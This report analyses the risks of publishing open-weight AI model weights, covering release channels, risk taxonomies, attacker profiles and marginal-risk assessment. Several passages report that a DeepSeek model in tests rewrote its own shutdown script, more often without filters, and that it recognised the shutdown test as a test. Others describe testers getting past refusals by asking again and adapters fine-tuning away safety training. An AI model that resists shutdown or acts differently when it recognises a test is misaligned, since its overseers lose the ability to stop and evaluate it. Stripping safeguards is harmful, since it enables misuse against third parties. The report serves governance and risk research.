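# Risk Categories and Monitoring Duties for Open-Weight Foundation Models

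## What changes when a developer publishes a model's weights?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on very broad data and other people then adapt to many uses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which introduced the term, describes such models as intermediary assets, a base for further work rather than a finished product. For example, the same model can power both a customer-service chatbot and a programming assistant.

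Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. The model turns an input into an output by combining these numbers according to a fixed plan, its architecture. The file can be very big. *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the page for the Chinese company Moonshot AI's newest model on the download platform Hugging Face, lists 2.8 trillion of these numbers, or parameters, which would fill about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Anyone who has the file can run the model or fine-tune it. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes the numbers and so the model's behaviour. It costs a small fraction of what the original training did.

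While a model's weights are private, they stay on machines the developer controls, and everyone else uses the model by sending requests to those machines. Once the weights are published, anyone can run the model elsewhere and change it without going through the developer. Much of AI risk management grew up around private weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a companion to an existing general framework, written because many of the general framework's protocols assume that the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. It is a joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a developer that publishes the weights of its GLM models.

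### Open-weight and open source

An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. "Open source" is a stricter term, although people often apply it to any downloadable model. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a separate definition for AI. Under that definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms practical, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data that it cannot share, but must still describe that data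 in full.

Hardly any prominent model qualifies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data information. A permissive licence does not provide that information either. The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). That licence lets people do nearly anything with the files but includes no information about the training data. Full openness is possible, and Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released weights, data and code together.

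For questions of misuse, the weights matter most. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines openness by the weights alone, because many of the feared harms arise once the developer gives up exclusive control over them. A missing dataset hinders a researcher who wants to trace a model's bias to its source, but it doesn't hinder someone who wants to remove a safeguard.

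### From internal use to public download

Publishing the weights is one of several ways to release a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis at Tsinghua University, places these on a spectrum from a company's internal use to unrestricted release of weights, data and code. The table lists the steps in between. An API (application programming interface) lets other people's software send requests to a model.

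| Release channel | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use | Nothing | Change the model or shut it down |
| Restricted service | Selected organisations send requests | Pick and drop users, watch use, change filters |
| Public service (website or API) | Anyone who signs up sends requests | Ban users, watch use, change filters, withdraw the model |
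| Weights for approved applicants | Recipients run, change and copy the model | Decide who gets the first copies |
| Public download of weights | Anyone runs, changes and copies the model | Publish newer versions, ask platforms to remove files |
| Weights with data and code | As above, and retrace the training | As above |

Zhang considers the public release of weights the critical boundary because the developer can then no longer revoke access or shut the system down. Anthropic offered its Mythos model as a restricted service in 2026 because of concerns about the model's hacking ability. In practice, a developer may lose control earlier, when it shares the weights with a limited group. Meta meant its first LLaMA model for approved researchers, but the weights spread beyond them in March 2023. Kapoor and colleagues use this case to argue that restrictions on who may hold the weights are hard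 to enforce.

Developers can combine channels, and they can move along the spectrum over time, but only toward more open access. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. If something alarming had come up between the two releases, the company could have kept the weights private, but after 4 November it no longer had that choice. In a staged release, a developer opens access in steps and has to complete a check before each one, because the step can't be reversed.

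### Five properties of open weights

Kapoor and colleagues attribute five properties to open foundation models, and later work, Zhang's included, has adopted the list.

Publishing a model's weights broadens access to it. The developer can attach conditions, such as a minimum age, but can rarely verify that people meet them. Skill and hardware still limit use, substantially so for the largest models. Tse and colleagues expect deliberate misuse of frontier open-weight models to concentrate among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power. This protection weakens over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a research institute's running list of findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

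Open weights also allow greater customisation. Besides fine-tuning a model, people can quantise it (store each weight less precisely, so that the model fits on a smaller machine) or prune it (delete parts that contribute little). Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, but they limit what customers can do. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune without those limits, which helps both a team that wants better performance in a neglected language and someone who wants to train away the model's refusals. Fine-tuning can also damage safeguards unintentionally. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, benign datasets eroded a model's safety training.

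Once the weights are published, a hospital or a bank can run the model on its own hardware without sending patient or customer records to anyone else. For organisations under strict confidentiality rules, this can determine whether they use a model at all.

The developer cannot withdraw access to the published weights. It can ask platforms to take the files down, which stops new downloads from those platforms, but existing copies still work and their owners can share them through peer-to-peer networks. This permanence is useful to scientists because closed developers regularly retire old models, which makes experiments that relied on them impossible to repeat.

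Finally, the developer cannot by default monitor or moderate how the model is used. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish copies by where they run: on a person's or company's own machines, on a general cloud service such as Microsoft Azure, or on a dedicated model platform such as Together or Amazon Bedrock. Operators of dedicated platforms know which models they are running, so a developer might arrange some monitoring with them. A copy on a private machine has no outside operator with whom the developer could arrange this.

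The benefits of openness come from these same properties. When many people can modify a model, the developer is no longer the only one who decides what counts as acceptable behaviour. Outside researchers can inspect the model itself instead of probing it through a website, and smaller firms can build on it without paying to train their own. But developers of open-weight models generally lack the usage logs and user feedback that closed developers use to improve their products, which puts them at a commercial disadvantage as well as making monitoring harder. Tse and colleagues devote most of their document to risk, but they start from the benefits and accept that these may outweigh the marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do.

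### Why a filter stays behind

Suppose a developer runs a public chat service with a filter, a separate program on the developer's servers that blocks requests for help with malicious software before they reach the model. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter, and the same requests will reach it. The filter still works on the developer's servers, but it doesn't cover downloaded copies. Safeguards that run on the developer's servers, separately from the model, are service-level safeguards.

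According to ChinaTechNews, Concordia AI found in November 2026 that a DeepSeek model in tests tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters active and 40% of the time without them. Anyone who runs the weights without adding their own filters should expect a rate closer to 40%.

A developer can also train protections into the model, most commonly by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. These weight-level safeguards are included in the download, but the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, found them weak in practice. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few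 times, without having to reverse the training.

### Who handles the model

Between the training run and the person who reads the output there can be several parties, each with control over something different:

- The developer trains the model and publishes its weights.
- The host stores the files for download, as Hugging Face does, or runs the model for customers, as Together does.
- The adapter fine-tunes or otherwise changes the model and may publish the result, a derivative.
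- The application builder puts the original or a derivative into a product.
- The user works with that product, or with the model directly.

One person or organisation can fill several of these roles. Amazon trains open-weight models and also runs Bedrock, and a hobbyist with a powerful computer may be adapter, builder and user at once. The developer often has no contact with anyone further down the chain, which makes it harder to divide duties among the parties.

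### Where open-weight models stand in late 2026

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest, and its closest rivals in October 2026 included models from DeepSeek and the electronics maker Xiaomi (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Z.AI's GLM-5.3 leads on hacking skill by one measure. Outside China, Amazon published its Ergo model on 1 December, and Meta, Nvidia and the French company Mistral also have current open-weight models. People use these models heavily. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 were open-weight, according to Mozilla, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. This count leaves out local copies and the closed companies' own apps.

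How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on how the lag is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that combines many tests into one score, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because no stronger open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. These figures exclude models that closed developers have built but not released. In a May analysis using a different index, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

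Such averages hide large differences between tasks. In the results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 by 77.9 to 75.2 on DeepSWE, a public programming test. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, Kimi scores 13.1 and Fable 72.6. These are mostly a vendor's own measurements, made to present its own product, but *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, also found a larger gap on private tests, at eight to ten months compared with four to six on public ones. This may be because developers tune their models to tests they can see. However, Kimi also has only about half of Fable's score on a public test of scientific computing tasks in Amazon's table.

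The safety gap between open-weight and closed models that is watched most closely is in cyberattack capability. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as reverse engineering. On these, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack unaided. One of these networks takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer of them and the networks had no active defenders.

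Other testers got similar results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October.

AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. In July it could not say whether open-weight models would reproduce closed models' large jump in hacking ability that spring. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which AISI published on 8 December, provided an answer. On three new and better-protected simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, which represented the frontier of closed models in June. The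 lag had "broadly held", but the abilities that anyone could download had increased along with those of the best closed models.

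## How are the risks of a release sorted into categories?

The hacking skills that AISI measures can cause one kind of harm, but a developer about to publish a model's weights has to consider many others, from biological weapons to bad medical advice. Nobody can test a model for risk in general, so developers, regulators and researchers divide risk into categories and examine each one. A developer will probably not test for a harm that fits none of the categories on its list.

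### Four ways to divide risk

Most lists sort risks into domains by the kind of harm, such as cyberattack or fraud. These risk domains are practical for testing because each one needs its own experts, such as virologists to judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work and security engineers to judge its malware. But a domain can include events with very different causes. A criminal might use a model to wipe a hospital's files, or a technician's AI agent might delete them by mistake. The damage is similar in both cases, but the remedies have little in common.

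Risks can be sorted by cause. Misuse involves harm that someone intends, while an accident is unintended. A wider social effect, such as the loss of a whole type of job, comes from many people's combined use of AI, even if each use is acceptable by itself. Knowing the cause helps in choosing a remedy. For example, training a model to refuse harmful requests may hinder misuse, but it does not prevent an accident when the user never asked for anything harmful.

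Another way to sort risks is by who does the harm, which separates a lone teenager from a state intelligence service. Testers need this distinction to decide how much skill, money and time to put into attacking a model.

Lastly, risks can be sorted by where they arise in the chain from developer to user. TC260, the Chinese committee that writes national cybersecurity standards, does this in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which has separate chapters for risks inherent in AI, risks in its application, and secondary risks. Where a risk arises determines who can fix it. For example, only the developer can remove dangerous material from the original training data, while a badly designed product can be redesigned by the company that built it.

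### Broad catalogues

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of more than 1,700 risks collected from earlier publications, according to Zhang. Its compilers sort every risk in two ways.

The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by the entity that causes it (human, AI or other), the intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and the timing (pre-deployment, post-deployment or other). "Other" includes cases that the original publication left unclear. For example, the risk that a criminal uses a published model to write malware would count as human, intentional and post-deployment.

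Their domain taxonomy sorts the same risks by kind of harm, into seven domains with 24 subdomains:

| Domain | Subdomains |
| --- | --- |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
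| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Centralisation of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
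| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

A catalogue this wide helps developers avoid overlooking a risk. But it covers AI in general, and publishing weights can increase some of these risks while reducing others. Openness can reduce the centralisation of power, which Tse and colleagues count among its main benefits, and it can protect privacy. A developer who uses the catalogue only to look for new dangers would miss these improvements.

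*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) is a shorter catalogue for developers. It comes from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, and people from more than 40 institutions worked on it. Its risk landscape is a chart with two dividing lines.

Release risks can be sorted by where they come from and how well people understand them. Model risk comes from the foundation model itself and includes biases in its training data and weaknesses that attackers can exploit. Application risk comes from what people build with the model or do with it, and includes harm from incorrect outputs as well as malicious use. Risks are known if people have observed them and understand them reasonably well, and speculative if nobody has yet observed them repeatedly or studied them thoroughly. The Partnership on AI also marks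 each risk as a malicious use, a societal risk or neither.

The chart contains sixteen risks. Some also appear on the MIT list, such as disinformation, hallucination (a model's confident false statements), bias, automated surveillance and help with bioweapons. Others concern how companies make and run models, such as the treatment of workers who label training data.

Distinguishing model risks from application risks helps divide up work. Under the guidance, developers deal with model risks directly and help with some application risks, for example by giving application builders good documentation. But a lot can go wrong when someone adapts an open-weight model, and the guidance's list of participants goes straight from "model providers" to "application developers", with no separate place for adapters, who change the weights of somebody else's model and may then publish the result.

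### Short lists of severe risks

Regulators and developers of the most capable models usually work from a much shorter list. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is an influential example. One chapter deals with systemic risk, which in EU law means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The code names four such risks, and signatories with a model in this class have to assess all of them:

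- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- Loss of control: people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

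Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code's examples include major accidents, damage to privacy and non-consensual intimate images. A developer therefore has to judge for itself whether any risk beyond the four is large enough to count as systemic. This judgement matters because the EU attaches extra legal duties to systemic risk.

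DeepSeek's list is nearly the same. The company published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy's four domains are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The list omits radiological and nuclear weapons, but its definitions are close to the European ones. Loss of control means that people may become unable to reliably guide, modify or shut down a model, according to Liu (刘, 2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

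DeepSeek gives each model a separate risk tier in every domain, and these tiers help decide whether DeepSeek may publish the model's weights. A single overall score could hide a problem because, as ChinaTechNews explains, a model that trails the leaders on average may still be the most dangerous in one domain. For example, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 leads open-weight models in hacking by one measure, but not overall.

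Short lists of risks focus the most expensive tests on the worst outcomes, but they leave out most of what the MIT repository contains, including discrimination, ordinary fraud and product errors.

### What open weights add

None of these lists is specific to open weights. Tse and colleagues wrote one that is, in their November 2026 framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI. It has four misuse risks:

- Loss of visibility. The developer cannot watch how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular attack to a particular user.
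- Lower barriers for well-resourced malicious actors. Groups that already have computing power and skill can add the model to what they have, without anybody overseeing them.
- Tamperability. People can strip out the model's safety features. Once one person has done this and shared the derivative, many others can use it.
- Absence of enforceable content labelling. A hosted service can mark its output as AI-generated, for example with a watermark, which is a hidden signal in the text or image. Someone running the model locally can leave this out, and can also remove marking that the developer built into the weights.

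It also has two accident risks:

- Unintended degradation of safety mechanisms. An adapter with no bad intentions weakens the model's safety training by fine-tuning it.
- Propagation of flaws. Many products depend on a few base models, so one flaw can cause failures in all of them. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

Several of these items are conditions that make harms, such as a cyberattack or a wave of forged videos, more likely or harder to stop, rather than harms in themselves. Two examples are that a developer cannot see what people do with a model and that safeguards can be removed.

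This causes problems for anyone who treats the list as a complete set of risks. Loss of visibility applies to every open-weight model by definition, so it can't help a developer decide which models to publish. It also has no severity of its own, because that depends on whether the unobserved use is a student writing an essay or a weapons programme. The items also overlap. If a gang removes a model's refusals and uses it to produce unlabelled fake videos on its own computers, that crime falls under three of the four misuse risks, and a developer that scored each item and added up the scores would count it three times.

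However, Tse and colleagues wrote the list to accompany a general framework, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0* by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which already contains the harms. The new list explains how publishing the weights amplifies or alters them. Including causes is also normal in risk management. Zhang points out that, under the international standard ISO 31010, identifying a risk includes understanding its sources and how they could lead to harm. The MIT repository also mixes causes and harms, since "governance failure" and "dangerous capabilities" are conditions in much the same sense as tamperability.

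So the mixture is a problem of naming more than of substance. The list is most useful when a developer pairs it with a list of harms and asks how much each condition matters for each harm. Missing labels matter a lot for disinformation but hardly at all for a biological weapon. Tamperability matters for both, so testers should examine the model with its refusals removed.

Later in their framework, Tse and colleagues analyse risk along four dimensions: the environment in which people deploy the model, the people or faults that could trigger harm, the capabilities that make it possible, and society's capacity to withstand it. Lost visibility fits naturally under the first. Tamperability affects the third, because a developer has to consider what a skilled adapter could get the model to do as well as how it behaves at release.

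### Does loss of control belong on the list?

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their risk list because they know of no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse than closed release does. They intend to add it if such evidence appears. They leave out "systemic" risks for the same reason. By "systemic" they seem to mean broad effects on society, rather than the EU's category, which includes cyberattacks and biological weapons.

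The same framework does not list loss of control among the risks of release, but it adopts the red lines of Framework 2.0, which do include it. If a model crosses one of these red lines, the developer is supposed to suspend the release.

The two positions are logically compatible because the risk list covers only what openness adds, while a red line marks what is unacceptable however the model reaches its users. A model that resists being shut down, for example, could be as dangerous on a company's servers as on anyone else's. But people often use risk lists to plan their tests. A developer that used this one would have no loss-of-control tests, so it couldn't tell whether its model had crossed the red line.

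DeepSeek avoids this gap by making loss of control one of its four domains. ChinaTechNews reports that the domain covers autonomous self-replication and self-improvement. It also reports that DeepSeek's policy refers to the red lines in Framework 2.0, so the two developers list different risks despite starting from the same document.

There are reasons to expect that publishing the weights makes loss of control worse. If a published model starts to behave dangerously, no one can switch off every copy. Adapters can also change how a model tends to behave. Liu reports that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that is able to deceive from one that is also inclined to, and fine-tuning might turn the first into the second.

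There are also reasons to doubt it. A common worry about closed models is that one might copy itself out of its developer's servers, but this matters less for a published model, which anyone can already run. Open weights also help researchers trying to understand and prevent such behaviour, since some of this work requires direct access to the weights.

The most relevant test results come from Concordia AI's own *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which includes loss of control as one of five areas. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment but had no power to revise or veto it. The model showed only limited ability to replicate itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. But in these tests it sometimes rewrote its own shutdown script, and did so far more often without the provider's filters.

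That difference looks like the evidence that Tse and colleagues found lacking, but it is weak. Concordia AI found that the model often recognised the shutdown benchmark as a test, and advises interpreting the results cautiously. A host can also add its own filters around a downloaded model. And a model that edits a script in a test environment is still far from being one that people can no longer stop.

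Leaving loss of control off the list is therefore reasonable if the list covers only marginal risk, but that is a poor reason not to test for it. The test is the same whether or not openness makes the problem worse, and a developer that publishes the weights needs the result before release.

### Who might do the harm?

The danger of misuse depends on the user as well as the model. A detailed protocol for growing a virus is of little use to someone without a laboratory, and an expert may not need it. Yet developers' descriptions of the attackers they worry about are often very vague. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve companies in April 2026 and collected every description of an attacker for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The AI company Magic specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth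 of computing. Others wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker.

Two laboratories can report that a model gives "little help to novices" but mean different people by "novices". Zhang therefore proposes that testers describe the attacker in advance, using six attributes with fixed tiers.

| Attribute | What it measures | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
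| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical sophistication | Skill in using and changing AI models | Basic, intermediate, advanced, expert, pioneer |
| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in, say, biology or hacking, without AI help | Uninformed, aware, educated, skilled, authoritative |
| Organisational capacity | Size and structure of the group | Siloed, group, specialised, structured, institutional |
| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities already available | General, privileged, dedicated, extensive |
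| Financial capacity | Money available to buy more | Under $1,000; to $50,000; to $1 million; to $10 million; above |
| Time horizon | Duration of the effort, with preparation | Under a day; to a week; to a month; to six months; longer |

The tiers allow 12,500 profiles. Zhang based some of the tiers on records of real attacks. The financial tiers draw on an analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The evidence for the time tiers is less consistent because it covers different stages of an operation. For physical attacks, Zhang used the time terrorists spent planning, and for cyberattacks, the time intruders stayed in a network before someone noticed them. Zhang treats both as rough guides.

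Two examples show why the separate attributes are useful. A radicalised graduate student in microbiology works alone with almost no money, but has access to a university laboratory and several months to work. A criminal gang of five has moderate funds and some skill with AI, but little knowledge of its target and only a few days to act. The two call for different tests, which a single label such as "moderately capable" could hide. Because the student already knows the biology, testers should check whether the model helps an expert to plan and organise the work. For the gang, they should check whether the model can supply the missing knowledge.

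The examples also show that the tiers are difficult to apply. Zhang describes the student as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, but puts the student in the "intermediate" tier, which is for people who run their own models. The gang rents its infrastructure, but Zhang puts it in the tier for people who own and control theirs. If the scheme's designer applies the tiers inconsistently, two laboratories probably will too. With tiers, they could at least see where they disagreed, which is impossible with a phrase like "well-resourced".

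This matters more when a developer cannot limit access. Publishing a model's weights makes them available to students, gangs and every state intelligence service at once, so the developer has to predict before release what each could do. According to Zhang, however, major open-weight developers had mostly not published any description of the attackers they had in mind.

Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools; skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine; professional teams, who can modify it thoroughly; and well-resourced actors, who have means comparable to those of the model's original developer. But a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the derivative, which an ordinary user can then download.

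With open weights, an attacker who lacks technical skill can use a model that someone else has modified. Zhang's matrix doesn't capture this because it describes one attacker at a time. Testers who assume a low-skilled attacker should still assume that person has the best modified version someone else is likely to make. Other attributes are harder to get from other people. The microbiology student could download a model without refusals in an afternoon, but would still need the laboratory.

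### Two test cases

Suppose an adapter fine-tunes an open-weight image model to produce sexual images of real people from ordinary photographs, then uploads the modified model to a hosting platform. Thousands of people download it and use it to make such images of classmates or colleagues.

Suppose a small company fine-tunes an open-weight language model on ordinary medical conversations and sells it to clinics as a chatbot. The training data is harmless, but fine-tuning still weakens the model's safety training. When a patient in crisis asks about lethal doses, the chatbot answers the question, whereas the original model would have directed the patient to emergency help.

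| Scheme | Sexual images of real people | Weakened medical chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Human, intentional, post-deployment | Unintentional; entity and timing unclear |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Overreliance, or lack of robustness |
| Partnership on AI | Non-consensual imagery, an application risk | An application risk by its effect, a model risk by its source |
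| EU code | Outside the four named risks; an example of others to consider | Outside the four; possibly a public health risk if very widespread |
| Tse and colleagues | Tamperability, loss of visibility, no labelling | Unintended degradation of safety mechanisms |
| DeepSeek | No clear place | No clear place |
| Zhang | Outside the scope | No attacker to describe |

The sexual images clearly fit the broad catalogues. The Partnership on AI lists them by name, and sexual imagery appears in MIT's definition of targeted manipulation. But the adapter who made the derivative, the platform that hosts it and the user who chose a victim have different responsibilities, and the MIT causal scheme records only a single human cause. The Partnership on AI's category has a similar weakness, because it treats malicious use as an application risk even though the adapter changed the model itself.

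The list by Tse and colleagues explains well why the images are hard to stop. The adapter could alter the model, the developer cannot see it happening, and the images carry no reliable label. The list omits the harm to the person pictured. Their framework also covers only general-purpose models near the frontier, so a modest image generator may fall outside it. DeepSeek's harmful manipulation domain concerns large-scale persuasion and deception, so it does not fit images aimed at one person at a time. Zhang's taxonomy covers only mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks, but filling it in for this case shows that the user needs no special knowledge, organisation, equipment or money, because the adapter already does the difficult part.

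The chatbot exactly matches Tse and colleagues' description of unintended degradation. It is harder to place in the other schemes because its weights are open. The MIT causal taxonomy divides time into before and after deployment, but this model was in effect deployed twice, first when the developer released it and again when clinics began using it, and the company weakened it in between. It is also unclear whether to call this a model risk, since the fault lies in the model's weights but the developer's original was sound.

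None of the severe-risk lists clearly includes the chatbot, because one company's dangerous product can seriously harm its patients without being a catastrophe for society. A developer that tested only the four domains could truthfully report finding no unacceptable risk, and the company could rely on that report without learning that its own fine-tuning had made the chatbot unsafe. The developer can warn those who adapt the model that this may happen, but only the company can test the version its patients will use.

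## How much risk does publishing the weights add?

A gang that wants to send fraudulent emails can write them by hand, use a free chatbot or run an open-weight model. To find out what a new release changes, a developer has to compare the world with the release to the baseline, the world without it. The difference in risk is the release's marginal risk, while absolute risk is the total from all sources.

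Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are too rare to give reliable probabilities. Nobody can observe how often a model leads to a biological attack, but testers can check whether people do better on part of the task with the model than without it. Marginal risk works best for harms that already exist, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends it for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than new ones, such as an AI system escaping human control. New harms have no existing risk to subtract, so their marginal risk is the same as their total risk.

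### Six steps

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for assessing misuse, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security:

1. Identify the threat. The assessor names the misuse, how it would happen, and who would attempt it with what resources. "Cybersecurity" is too broad, because writing malware and searching software for flaws need separate analyses.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm would occur without open models.
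3. Describe the existing defences, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds little. Nor does a fraudulent email that filters would catch whether a person or a model wrote it.
5. Judge how easily defences could adapt to whatever is new, including by using AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

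They then applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. All seven identified a threat, at least in part, but the studies of targeted phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence of marginal risk. The biological study also left out the existing risk, which matters because much of the information a model can give about dangerous pathogens is already online. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the studies could not show by themselves that open models had made society less safe, not that the studies were wrong.

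Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases of their own. One was attackers searching software for flaws. Attackers already had free automated tools for this, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in doing it with open models. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. The researchers therefore rated the marginal risk as low.

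For sexual images of real people, by contrast, the marginal risk was considerable and good defences were hard to find. People had long made these images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them using older techniques. But a fine-tuned open model can depict a particular person and takes little skill to use. Many image models also run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread isn't feasible.

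These ratings date from February 2024, and the low rating rested on three stated assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Open-weight models have since become much better at hacking, and AISI's tests put them only months behind the best closed models. The low rating may still be right, but someone would need to redo the analysis before relying on it.

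Even a complete assessment does not settle whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps don't cover the balance of risks and benefits, the downsides of withholding a model, or dangers that nobody has thought of.

### The NTIA report

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the US Department of Commerce to report on powerful models with public weights. The task went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in that department, which received 332 public comments and published its findings in July 2024. Under NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a risk or benefit counts as marginal if it meets three conditions:

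- It is greater for open-weight models than for closed ones.
- It is greater than for other technologies, such as search engines, and for less powerful AI models.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models whose weights are already public.

The last condition applies only to policies that would restrict publication. Since nobody can recall the models already released, a restriction is worthwhile only if later models would add risk beyond what those models pose. NTIA also warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

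NTIA found it difficult to assess risks against all three conditions with the evidence available. It could not show that restrictions were justified, or that they never would be. Restrictions might keep some dangerous tools from some people, but they could also slow safety research and drive investment abroad, and they would achieve little if developers in other countries published similar models. NTIA therefore recommended that the government monitor the risks by collecting evidence through research and, where appropriate, compulsory audits, and comparing it with thresholds set in advance. The government should also be ready to restrict access if a model crossed those thresholds. One measure NTIA proposed was the lag between closed and open models, because capabilities in closed models show what people will later be able to download.

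NTIA recognised a serious weakness in this plan. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence for a restriction may arrive only after a developer has published the dangerous weights. The report also covered only models with at least ten billion parameters, while people were using much smaller ones to make sexual images of real people and of children. A restriction within that scope would have missed the case where Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk.

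The recommendation lost its political backing within months. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged developers to release open-weight models. Some of the monitoring still happens. CAISI, which is also part of the Department of Commerce, compares open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks and so measures the kind of lag NTIA wanted the government to track. But NTIA also wanted thresholds that would prompt action, and CAISI's comparisons alone don't commit anyone to act.

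### Which baseline?

Suppose testers ask people to attempt a harmful task using different tools. In this invented example, 34% succeed with a model that a developer is considering publishing.

| Baseline | Success with the baseline | What the candidate adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 20% | 14 points |
| Best existing open-weight model | 31% | 3 points |
| Closed service | 35% | −1 point |

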